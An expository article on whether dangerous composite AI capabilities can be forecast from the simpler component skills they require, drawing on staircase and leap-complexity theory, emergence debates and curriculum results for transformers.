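# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from the simpler skills they are built on

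## What the forecast claims and what it would need

A composite capability is an ability of an AI model that consists of simpler abilities or computations, called its components, used together or in sequence. Attacking a computer network is one example, because the attacker has to get into a first machine, run code there, move on to other machines and avoid detection throughout. Another is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to new hardware and keeps the copy running.

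Developers and governments would like to know when a model is close to a dangerous composite capability. One way would be to watch for the simpler skills it is built on, which Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call "precursory capabilities". Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs locksmithing, which requires precision and good hand-eye coordination, and must first be able to see or feel the vault. If a model also has to acquire the simpler skills first, developers and governments can treat their appearance as an early warning of the complex one.

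### How a network learns

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training by gradient descent repeatedly runs the network on some examples, measures how wrong its outputs are (the loss), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A language model trains on text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The people who train it choose the data and the procedure but not which skills form or in what order, so they have to discover the order.

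Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head has an attention pattern, a table of weights that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For example, one head may always draw on the previous token, while another may draw on an earlier occurrence of the same word. A circuit is a set of connected parts, often several heads in different layers, that together carry out one identifiable computation. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, belong to the best-understood circuit in transformers.

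A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. With enough checkpoints, a researcher can find when a skill appeared. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* using Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, with a cluster in the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

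The emergence point of a capability is the first checkpoint at which it passes a stated threshold, such as answering half of the test questions correctly. A precursor signal is a measurement of one of the capability's components, taken from the model's behaviour or from inside the network, and used to predict the capability. An alarm occurs when the signal passes its own threshold, and lead time is the interval from the alarm to the emergence point. A false alarm is an alarm for a capability that never appears, and a miss is a capability that appears without an earlier alarm. In practice, "never" has to mean "not by a set date", because if a component has been present in a series of models for a year and the capability hasn't appeared, the alarm may be false or the lead time may just be long.

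### Five premises

The case for early warning rests on five premises:

1. A model learns the whole only after it has learned the parts.
2. People can name the parts before the whole has appeared.
3. They can measure those parts.
4. The gap between the parts and the whole is long enough to act in, and regular enough from one model to the next to plan around.
5. The parts seldom appear without the whole following.

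The argument depends on all of them. If models can learn a dangerous capability without the simpler skills, the forecast will miss it. If nobody can identify or measure the right skills, there is nothing to monitor. If the warning comes a day ahead in one model and two years ahead in the next, it is accurate but of little use. And if the skills are widespread in models that lack the capability, people will learn to ignore the warnings.

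The forecast requires someone to name a capability's parts in advance, and this is the requirement that research so far has done least to show can be met. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, reports that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are retrospective. Researchers analyse the finished mechanism, work out a measure of it, and then apply that measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training. This method can't be used to watch a live run for a capability that no model has yet shown, because there is no finished mechanism to analyse.

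Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a model can complete 90% of a procedure correctly, fail at the last step, and score zero on a pass/fail test. Scoring the sub-tasks separately shows how far the model got. They also want experts to agree on thresholds while designing the test, before the results are in. This matters for forecasting because anyone who can move a threshold afterwards can lengthen or shorten the lead time.

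### Three senses of "prerequisite"

The word "prerequisite" is ambiguous in the premise about learning order. Calling a component a prerequisite can be a claim about the task, about training or about the finished network. A small task from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these claims. The model is given "run" and has to output "RUNNING", which requires forming the gerund and then putting it in capitals.

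Capitalisation is part of this task by definition, since an answer in lower case is wrong. We can check such a claim by analysing the task, without testing a model. But that analysis doesn't show how a network reaches the answer. A network could store "run, RUNNING" as a single association and have no general ability to capitalise. Liu and colleagues built 38 composite tasks by chaining simpler operations, so they know the parts exactly. They stress that these dependencies describe how the tasks were designed, not what happens inside a model.

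A different claim is that the model has to learn capitalisation before it can do the full task. To test this, a researcher removes the examples that teach capitalisation from the training data, trains the model again and checks whether it still learns the full task. The order in which the skills appear in a single ordinary run is not enough evidence, because a model might capitalise at step 2,000 and do the full task at step 5,000 only because capitals are common in the data. The experiment is expensive. Barez and colleagues note that researchers seldom manipulate training data at realistic scale. They cite as an exception a team that trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text to keep out knowledge related to biological hazards. However, that team filtered out the hazardous knowledge itself, not a small skill on which a larger one depends.

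Finally, the trained network may reuse its capitalisation circuit whenever it does the full task. To test this, the researcher disables (ablates) the circuit and checks whether the task fails. Of the experiments on a model, this one takes the fewest resources, but its result is easy to overinterpret. As Barez and colleagues explain, ablating a head in the final model shows that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the capability developed because the circuit formed. The parts that carry out an algorithm can also change during training while the algorithm persists, so a result at one checkpoint may not hold at the next.

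Baherwani and colleagues ran the reverse experiment. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint at which a model could do a task into the checkpoint just before it, and recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier model lacked, but it is worth very little as a warning, because the patterns and the capability arrived within the same interval between checkpoints.

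Early warning depends on the claim about training, but the vault example supports only the claim about the task. Sometimes the claim about the task holds and the claim about training does not. Liu and colleagues made 76 comparisons between a composite task and its parts, and in 22 of them the composite emerged before at least one part. In the other 54, it emerged no earlier than any of its parts.

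### What an alarm is worth, and what silence is worth

Suppose that 10% of 1,000 models will acquire some capability, and that the alarm sounds beforehand for 95% of those models and also sounds for 50% of the rest. The alarm then sounds for 95 of the 100 models that acquire the capability and for 450 of the 900 that don't. Since 95 of the 545 alarms are correct, an alarm raises the probability that a model will acquire the capability from 10% to about 17%.

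The absence of an alarm is much more informative. The alarm does not go off for 5 models that acquire the capability and 450 that do not, so a model that does not trigger it has about a 1% chance of acquiring the capability. An alarm multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, while no alarm multiplies them by 0.05/0.50, or one tenth. Lacking a component skill is therefore strong evidence that a model will not acquire the capability soon, while having the skill is weak evidence that it will.

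These figures depend on different premises. For an alarm to mean a 50% chance that the dangerous capability will appear, it would have to sound in only about 11% of the cases where the capability does not appear. The component skills would therefore have to appear only rarely without the capability. Basic skills will not meet this requirement, just as hand-eye coordination is necessary for burglary but almost no one who has it is a burglar. More specialised skills would make the alarm more accurate, but they also tend to be closer to the final capability, so the alarm would give less warning.

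The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the dangerous capability cannot arrive without its component skills and the tests detect those skills when they are present. If the alarm missed 30% of arrivals instead of 5%, the probability that the capability arrives would be about 6% even when no alarm had sounded, which is much less reassuring.

Whether a miss or a false alarm is worse depends on how the forecast is used. Barez and colleagues describe work on forecasting whether a model will memorise particular training text. A miss there means paying for a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm means throwing away a cheap trial run, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms. That makes less sense where each alarm halts an expensive project.

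### How smooth parts make a sudden whole

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^{10}$.

| Reliability of each step | Average failed steps in ten | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 0.80 to 0.95 is an improvement of less than a fifth, but it makes the success rate on the whole task more than five times as high. At 0.60 per step, a model that already gets most steps right would more often than not fail every question in a 100-question test of the whole task. At that level, a monitor that scores the steps has an advantage over one that scores only the outcome.

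But the same arithmetic can produce a lead time even if the network learns all ten steps side by side and none depends on any other. Suppose the alarm sounds when success on each step reaches 80%, and the capability counts as present when success on the whole task reaches 50%. The whole task reaches 50% when each step reaches about 93%, so the alarm comes first. Seeing the parts appear before the whole is weak evidence of dependence when the scoring rule guarantees that order.

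*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) instead calculates how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a given level $s$. If step accuracy $p$ is constant, steps are independent and the model never corrects itself, that length is $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. At $s = 0.5$, this gives about 14 steps for a step accuracy of 0.95, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. Gains in step accuracy that look negligible on a short test can therefore multiply the length of task a model can finish.

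Real models can do better or worse on a chain of steps than they would if each step failed independently. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long chains of software calls. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments on their own, which would give about 35% on chains of twenty if failures were independent, but it passed 72.7%. Part of that gap comes from grading, because the chains did not receive every check that the separate segments did. *h1* (2025) found the opposite with chained school mathematics problems. A model with 82.8% accuracy on single problems would be expected to solve 57% of chains of three, but it solved 20%. The model lacked something besides the ability to do each listed step, perhaps the ability to carry a result forward. A forecast that omits this component would predict the full capability too early.

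Variation between tasks also distorts the calculation. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 in half of a set of ten-step tasks and 0.80 in the other half, average success is about 51%, whereas the average step reliability of 0.895 predicts 33%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues more generally that graphs of success against task length cannot distinguish an agent that fails less as a task goes on from a mixture of easier and harder tasks. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of task, but concluded in 2026 that the rate probably declines during a task, which, by the paper's argument, the graphs alone cannot establish either.

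### Is sudden emergence an artefact of the metric?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolation from small models cannot predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps in ability come from researchers' choice of metric. Their model uses the compounding argument again. It assumes that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ negative. The probability of one correct token is then $\exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$. A metric that requires $L$ correct tokens in a row raises this probability to the power $L$, which turns a smooth curve into a sharp one, while a metric that counts wrong tokens stays nearly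 linear.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the arithmetic of the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on four-digit addition jumped as models got larger, while the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. On a larger test set, small models that had seemed to do no better than chance scored above it. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported emergent abilities were artifacts of the metric, but they did not rule out that models can have real ones.

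Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because writing 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also review experiments in which performance still jumps when it is measured with continuous metrics.

The most informative of these comes from Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025). In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, they trained many copies of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. In one experiment they reset the top of a small language model 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the runs split into two groups, one near zero accuracy and one at or above the 25% that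 guessing would give. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. The groups differed mostly in whether a run had learned to answer in the required format, a modest skill, but the pattern also appeared in addition tasks. In those tasks, the chance of a successful run rose gradually with model size over the range in which the typical run's performance jumped.

Baherwani and colleagues similarly found that chance affects when a model learns a skill. They followed ten seeds at each of five model sizes on a simple repetition task. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten seeds at each of the two largest sizes did. The point at which the skill emerged varied from seed to seed. The probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints.

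So the metric explains some sudden emergence but not all of it, as Barez and colleagues also conclude in their survey of November 2026. When the suddenness comes from compounding, scores on the steps will show a forecaster that the capability is coming. When a network forms a new attention pattern between one checkpoint and the next, behavioural scores may stay flat until it happens, and any warning would have to come from something that changes earlier inside the network. When the outcome depends on the random seed, the lead time from one training run is a single sample from a distribution. Nobody has measured that distribution for large models, because nobody trains a large model eighty times with different seeds.

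## Functions that gradient descent learns one step at a time

Researchers have proved that, for one family of artificial tasks, a network must find some parts of the answer before it can learn the rest quickly. Because they design the tasks, they know what the parts are and can calculate roughly how long the network will take to learn each one.

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, called coordinates, which are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The network has to predict a target that depends on only a few coordinates, which are not specified in advance. We call the relevant ones $z_1, z_2$ and so on. The targets are sums of products such as $z_1z_2z_3$, which is not very restrictive because every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products. Knowing only some of a product's factors doesn't help predict it, so someone who knows three of the factors in $z_1z_2z_3z_4$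 still has only an even chance of guessing its sign.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared a single long product with a "staircase", a sum in which each product has one more coordinate than the last. With four coordinates, the targets are

$$\text{staircase: } z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad \text{single product: } z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

In their experiment, the inputs had 30 coordinates and the longest product multiplied ten of them. A five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly, learning the shortest terms first. When trained with the same settings on the ten-way product alone, the network made no progress, even though that product is the last term of the staircase.

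### How each coordinate exposes the next

A hidden unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of the inputs, $w\cdot x = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$, and passes it through a fixed curve $\sigma$. The weights start out random and small, typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, which is 0.1 for $d=100$. While the network's output is still close to zero, gradient descent pushes the weight on coordinate $i$ in proportion to

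$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(z)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_i\right],$$

the average of the target $h$ times the slope of the curve times the coordinate.

With small weights the slope is nearly constant, so the push on each weight depends on whether the target correlates with that weight's coordinate. The staircase correlates with $z_1$, because $z_1\times z_1$ is always 1 and the other terms average out to zero, so $w_1$ starts growing at once. The staircase does not correlate with $z_2$, because $z_1z_2\times z_2=z_1$, which averages to zero. But once $w_1$ has grown, the slope varies with $z_1$, roughly as $\sigma'(0)+\sigma''(0)w_1z_1$. Multiplying the leftover $z_1$ by the $w_1z_1$ in the slope gives $w_1$, which does not average to zero, so the push on $w_2$ is now proportional to $w_1$. By the same argument, the push on $w_3$ is proportional to $w_1w_2$, and the push on $w_4$ to $w_1w_2w_3$.

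The single product has no term to start this growth. The push on $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2w_3w_4$, which is about 0.001 at the start when $d=100$. The same holds for the other three weights, so all four have to grow together. If they share a common size $w$, they grow at a rate of about $w^3$, and getting from 0.1 to 1 takes on the order of 100 units of training time. Each step uses one random example, whose noise is far larger than the push. Averaging out this noise requires steps of about $1/d^2$, or 1/10,000 of a unit, so training takes about a million steps. The staircase gives a strong enough signal for steps of size $1/d$ and needs about a hundred steps. Both step counts ignore constants and logarithms.

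### Leap complexity

This argument simplifies the analysis by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, who reduced the difficulty of a target to one number, its leap. List the products in some order and count how many new coordinates each one introduces. The largest count is the worst jump in that order, and the leap is the smallest worst jump that any order allows. If $S_i$ is the set of coordinates in the $i$-th product,

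$$\mathrm{Leap}(h)=\min_{\text{orders}}\ \max_i\ \bigl|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\bigr|.$$

A target of leap $k$ should take on the order of $d^{\max(k-1,\,1)}$ steps, again up to constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap | Order of steps | With $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| $z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 2 | $d$ | 100 |
| $z_1z_2\cdots z_6$ | 6 | $d^5$ | 10,000,000,000 |
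| $z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2\cdots z_6$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| $z_1+z_1z_2+\dots+z_1z_2\cdots z_6$ | 1 | $d$ | 100 |

Adding $z_1z_2$ to the four-way product makes the target more complicated but about ten thousand times faster to learn, because the network can find two coordinates from the added term and then has only two left to find. Kernel methods, which work with a fixed set of features, need at least on the order of $d^4$ examples with or without the added term. The speed-up therefore comes from how the network changes its features during training, and analysing the task alone would not reveal it.

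The general formula is a conjecture, but Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, trained one layer at a time with the weights kept within bounds. Their experiments with ordinary training also fit the formula. One target was $z_1$ plus the products of the first 5, first 9 and first 14 coordinates, with $d=100$. The network learned the four terms in turn, in roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps.

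### What the merged-staircase theorem proves

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) asked which targets a network can learn from a number of examples proportional to $d$. They assumed a wide two-layer network, uniformly random inputs of plus and minus ones, a fixed number of relevant coordinates, and training that uses each example once. Under these assumptions, a leap of 1, which they call the merged-staircase property, is necessary and nearly sufficient.

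The function $z_1+z_1z_2z_3$ shows why the condition is necessary. When $d$ is very large, the starting weights on coordinates 2 and 3 are effectively zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size they share, so both stay at zero, and no choice of learning rates lets the network learn the three-way product within the given number of examples. The network can still learn the target with more examples, so the condition is necessary only for learning it fast.

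The condition is only nearly sufficient because some symmetric targets meet it but still aren't learned. In $z_1+z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_4$, swapping coordinate 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 leaves the function unchanged. The weights on coordinates 1 and 2 therefore stay equal, and the network gives $z_1z_3$ and $z_2z_3$ the same coefficient, although only $z_1z_3$ is in the target. If the coefficients of the target's terms are random, the probability of such a failure is zero.

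The property is also less strict than the staircase example suggests. The target $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ has leap 1 because the single terms already include all four coordinates, so the long product adds no new ones. The network has to learn which coordinates matter, but it doesn't have to learn $z_1z_2$ or $z_1z_2z_3$ on the way. A forecaster who assumed that a four-way product must build on two-way and three-way products would monitor the wrong components.

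### Plateaus, saddle points and simplicity

When a target has large leaps, the loss during training has long plateaus separated by sudden drops. On each plateau, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero although the loss still falls in some directions. Training moves from one saddle point to the next, a pattern known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain why several kinds of network, including simplified attention models, learn simple solutions first, where "simple" means using few units. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. Training can therefore approach the best solution available with one effective unit, which is often a saddle point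 of the full network, and later leave it for a solution with two. In attention models, the units are heads.

This tendency, called simplicity bias, can make a network learn things in a fixed order even when none of them depends on another. A linear network learns each pattern in the data at a rate set by the pattern's strength. Suppose the network's learned versions of two patterns, with strengths $s_1>s_2$, both start at a tiny size $\varepsilon$. By the time the stronger one is fully learned, the weaker one has reached roughly $\varepsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$. If $\varepsilon$ is a millionth and the weaker pattern has half the strength of the other, that is 0.001, so the two steps are clearly separate. At 90% of the strength it is about 0.25, and the steps nearly merge. The weaker pattern comes second only because it is weaker, so a forecaster who took the stronger one for a prerequisite would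 be wrong.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. Zhang and colleagues note that the same architectures can learn smoothly if their weights start out differently. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) extends the analysis to attention trained from small initial weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves a bias towards simple solutions for the first escape from a saddle, but only suggests that the rest of the sequence follows. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), this account applies best early in training and in simple settings. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has fully established how it relates to the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers.

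The training data also affect whether a network learns in stages. In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) trained two-layer networks to tell apart two classes of inputs that differed in one easy feature (the average), one harder feature (the covariance) and one very hard feature (higher-order correlations). The error fell in stages separated by long plateaus, whereas on real photographs the same kind of network improved smoothly. When Bardone and Goldt correlated the hidden variables behind the harder and the very hard feature, the plateaus vanished, and the network began to learn the very hard feature after about ten thousand training steps instead of a million. Their analysis of a single neuron explains this by showing that, with the correlation, the neuron learns the very hard feature at the same pace as the easier one that helps it. This makes early warning harder, because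 the correlation also removes most of the interval between learning the two features.

### Using the same example twice

All the step counts so far assume that training uses each example once. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (*Repetita Iuvant*, 2024) changed only this assumption, taking two gradient steps on each example before moving to the next. They proved that, for normally distributed inputs, a two-layer network trained this way finds the relevant directions of any polynomial target in a number of steps proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors. For a four-way product of such inputs with $d=100$, that is about a hundred steps instead of a million, even though the target has no lower terms.

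The first step changes the weights in proportion to the target value, so the gradient at the second step contains the square of that value. The square can correlate with the inputs in simpler ways than the value itself. For example, if the target is the product of four normally distributed coordinates, $z_1$ to $z_4$, its square tends to be large when any one of them is large, so gradient descent can find each coordinate separately.

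Repeating examples doesn't help a network learn products of plus and minus ones, whose square is always 1. Arnaboldi and colleagues list these functions, known as sparse parities, among the exceptions that remain hard. They also show that a network can learn some of the exceptions in sequence when the target links them to directions it has already found, a broader kind of staircase. So lower terms are still needed when the target takes only two values, but for many other targets they were needed only because no example was repeated. Since real training data contain repeats and near-duplicates, a prerequisite proved for single-use data may not hold in practice.

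### Deeper networks

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, July 2026) extended the staircase to networks whose depth grows with the size of the problem. In "hierarchical staircase functions", a new product can combine several earlier products instead of adding one coordinate at a time. With 16 inputs, for example, the target might contain eight products of two coordinates, four products of four, two products of eight and one product of all 16. The first layer learns the pairs, the second multiplies pairs into products of four, and so on, so the products double in length with each layer.

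The intermediate products are real prerequisites in this construction. Each layer forms combinations of the products it receives, keeps those that occur in the target and discards the rest. If the target had no four-way terms, the network would have nothing from which to build the eight-way ones. Ren and colleagues also prove that networks of fixed depth, with suitably bounded weights and smooth activations, can't even approximate some of these targets when $d$ is large. However, they built their network specifically for this task and trained it one layer and one weight at a time. It is still unknown whether ordinary gradient descent on a standard deep network would behave the same way.

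They also describe a case in which a network can learn every component of a function and still be far from learning the whole. The target is the sum of all $d$ coordinates plus the product of half of them. It has leap 1, and its single terms expose every coordinate immediately. But the network still has to work out which half of the coordinates the product contains, a problem known to be hard for many gradient-based methods. The merged-staircase theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the number of relevant coordinates is small and fixed.

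### What the order is worth as a warning

The order holds when the target contains the lower terms, so that learning each part reduces the loss by itself. For a language model, the equivalent would be text in which the smaller skill improves predictions even where the larger one isn't needed. That is plausible for capitalisation, but nobody can list the terms that make up the target for natural text, which they would need to compute its leap.

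When the lower terms are missing, gradient descent can still learn the full function, but slowly and without visible intermediate steps. Running a million training steps on a small network takes little compute. For a single product of normally distributed inputs, Abbe and colleagues proved that the weights on the right coordinates hardly move until near the end of the search, up to logarithmic factors. If the first layer stops training before then, a network of modest width can't approximate the target at all, however well its second layer is fitted. There would be no warning in the model's behaviour during this time, although experiments on parities have found some hidden progress inside the network.

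Even when the order holds, a forecaster can infer little about the rest of the function from the first part learned. A network trained on $z_1$ alone and a network trained on $z_1+z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5$ learn $z_1$ at about the same time. The second has more error left over, but a forecaster can use that only if they know how low the error could go. Lead times are also hard to extrapolate. In the experiment with products of 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, the formula gives two successive waits of about a million steps and then one of about a hundred million. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first two waits would underestimate the third by a factor of roughly a hundred.

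Developers can add missing intermediate steps to training. In *Chain-of-Sketch*, Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024) trained image models to classify whether a set of dots formed one ring or two. The connections of fewer than half the dots give no information about the answer. Models trained from scratch on the answer alone did not learn the task. They learned it when they were also trained to produce an intermediate picture with one ring coloured in. Adding such a step gives forecasters something to monitor, but it also makes the capability appear sooner. In the table above, the four-way product takes about a million steps to learn without a lower term and about a hundred with one.

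## Composing several functions inside a transformer

A staircase target contains its own easier terms, so every training example helps a network learn them. When a task applies several functions in a row, the easier versions are separate tasks, and whoever assembles the training data decides whether to include them. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that, for one such task, whether a transformer learns the long version efficiently can depend on this choice.

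Their motivating example is a prompt that says John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, then asks what day John plays. The prompt doesn't say that a quarterback plays football, so the model has to supply that link from its training.

### The k-fold composition task

The formal task replaces people and sports with the numbers 1 to $N$. A permutation of these numbers sends each one to a number in the same range, with no two going to the same place. Each input contains $k$ random permutations, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, and a starting number $x$. The task also has $k$ hidden permutations, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, which stay the same in every example and never appear in the input. The answer alternates between the two kinds:

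$$f_\pi(\sigma,x)=(\sigma_k\circ\pi_k\circ\dots\circ\sigma_1\circ\pi_1)(x).$$

One step means applying a hidden permutation and then the input permutation that follows it. Here is a case with $N=3$ and $k=2$:

| Number | $\pi_1$ (hidden) | $\sigma_1$ (input) | $\pi_2$ (hidden) | $\sigma_2$ (input) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Starting from 1, $\pi_1$ gives 2, $\sigma_1$ turns 2 into 3, $\pi_2$ turns 3 into 1, and $\sigma_2$ turns 1 into 2, so the answer is 2. The learner sees the two input columns, the starting number, and the answer, and has to work out the hidden columns from many such examples.

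### How each layer doubles the number of steps

When $k$ is a power of two, a transformer with $\log_2 k+1$ layers can solve the task exactly. Wang and colleagues show this by choosing the weights by hand. The input has one token for each entry of each input permutation, so the example has six tokens.

In the first layer, the token for number $j$ in $\sigma_i$ attends to the token for $\pi_i(j)$ in the same permutation and copies its value, which is the result of one step. This layer's attention weights therefore store the hidden permutations. In the example, the token for 1 in $\sigma_1$ attends to the token for 2 and copies the value 3. At the same time, the token for 3 in $\sigma_2$ attends to the token for 1 and copies the value 2. In the second layer, the token for 1 in $\sigma_1$, which now holds a 3, attends to the token for 3 in $\sigma_2$ and copies the answer, 2.

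Each later layer joins two equal-length stretches in the same way. For $k=8$, the four layers compute the results of one, two, four and eight steps. A task of 1,024 steps would need eleven layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) had found a similar construction for a related task in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. They also showed that, if a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds, the number of layers must grow with $\log k$ unless the layers are very wide.

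### Why examples of the whole task are not enough

Training may be unable to find a solution even when the network can represent it. Wang and colleagues study this using the statistical-query model, in which a learner chooses a function of the input and the answer and receives only the average of that function over all examples, with an error of up to $\tau$, the tolerance. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because each entry of the gradient is an average over examples. An average over $n$ random examples is typically off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so a tolerance of $\tau$ corresponds to about $1/\tau^2$ examples.

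They prove that a learner trained only on $k$-fold examples needs either at least $N^{ck}$ queries or a tolerance of at most $N^{-ck}$, for some constant $c>0$. By the rule of thumb above, either the running time or the number of examples is then exponential in $k$. The examples contain enough information, since a learner with unlimited computing time could learn from about $kN\log N$ of them.

The task is hard because partial knowledge of the hidden permutations is worth almost nothing. Suppose a learner guesses all of them, and its guess for $\pi_i$ is right for a fraction $a_i$ of the $N$ numbers. Once the guessed path leaves the true one, the random input permutations ensure that the two meet again only by chance. Following the two paths step by step shows that the guess beats the chance accuracy of $1/N$ by

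$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{Na_i-1}{N-1}.$$

A random guess at a hidden permutation gets one of its $N$ numbers right on average. If the learner's guess for one permutation is only that good, that permutation's factor is zero, and the learner does no better than chance even if it has the other $k-1$ permutations exactly right. With $N=5$ and $k=8$, a learner that has two of the five numbers right in every permutation beats chance by about 0.000012. Detecting an advantage that small takes roughly seven billion examples.

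Using each example twice made some long products easy to learn, but the lower bound here already covers methods that can query any function of the answer, including its square.

### Learning from easier tasks

Wang and colleagues then prove that a transformer can learn the task efficiently from a curriculum that starts with one-step examples and goes on to two steps, four steps and so on up to $k$. Each stage needs on the order of $k^4N^6$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling $k$ multiplies this number by 16 but squares the exponential bound.

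One-step examples work because they provide a useful gradient from the start of training. The answer to a one-step question about number $j$ in $\sigma_i$ is $\sigma_i(\pi_i(j))$. Within $\sigma_i$, only the token for $\pi_i(j)$ carries that value. In the other permutations, the value appears at a random position, so its effect averages out. The gradient therefore increases attention from $j$ to $\pi_i(j)$, and one large update can store all the hidden permutations in the first layer. The second layer then learns from two-step examples to combine the first layer's results.

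Training on all the lengths at once also works, with about the same number of examples. The layers still learn in order, because an untrained layer spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. That average contains no information about the answer, so the gradient for the layer above is zero. The upper layer can't start learning until the lower one has learned, so the lower layer is a prerequisite here in the sense that matters for early warning.

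The experiments agree with the theorems. A five-layer model trained on the curriculum learned 16-fold composition with $N=5$, and its loss on each length fell to zero after the corresponding stage. A four-layer model learned 8-fold composition from the mixture. A standard transformer, with learned embeddings and an ordinary optimiser, learned 4-fold composition from 100,000 mixed examples of one, two and four steps, but not from 4-fold examples alone.

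The proofs, however, concern a much simpler network. It has only attention layers with one head each, and its embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) are designed for the task and grow with $kN$. The weights that determine what each head copies are fixed in advance, because their gradient would vanish if they started at zero. Each layer also has its own output, which training matches to one task length. The theorems therefore show that gradient descent can find the doubling solution when the set-up assigns a length to each layer, but not that an ordinary transformer would find it.

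### What a monitor could infer

If a model has efficiently learned a deep composition from final answers alone, its training data probably included shorter ones. But the lower bound applies to random permutations, and more regular functions can be much easier to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". With 20 possible relations at each link, the models needed 100 times as many training questions for the four-link task as for the two-link task. When the first two relations were the same in every question, the four-link task needed no more than the two-link task, so the extra training data was needed because of the number of combinations rather than the number of links.

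Deciding which shorter skills to test is harder. A model that uses the doubling construction on an eight-step task never computes the result of the first three steps, so it could fail a three-step test and still pass an eight-step one. Someone who broke the task into parts would probably check whether a model could do the first step, then the first two, then the first three.

Trained networks do sometimes use doubling. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to predict the order of a set of objects after each of a series of rearrangements. By replacing parts of the models' internal states, they found that the number of consecutive rearrangements a model had combined grew exponentially with depth. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Some models also used a shortcut in which they first computed whether the total number of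 swaps was odd or even, then used the result to rule out some of the possible orders. Whether a model used the shortcut varied by chance between training runs, so a forecaster could not have been sure which components to measure.

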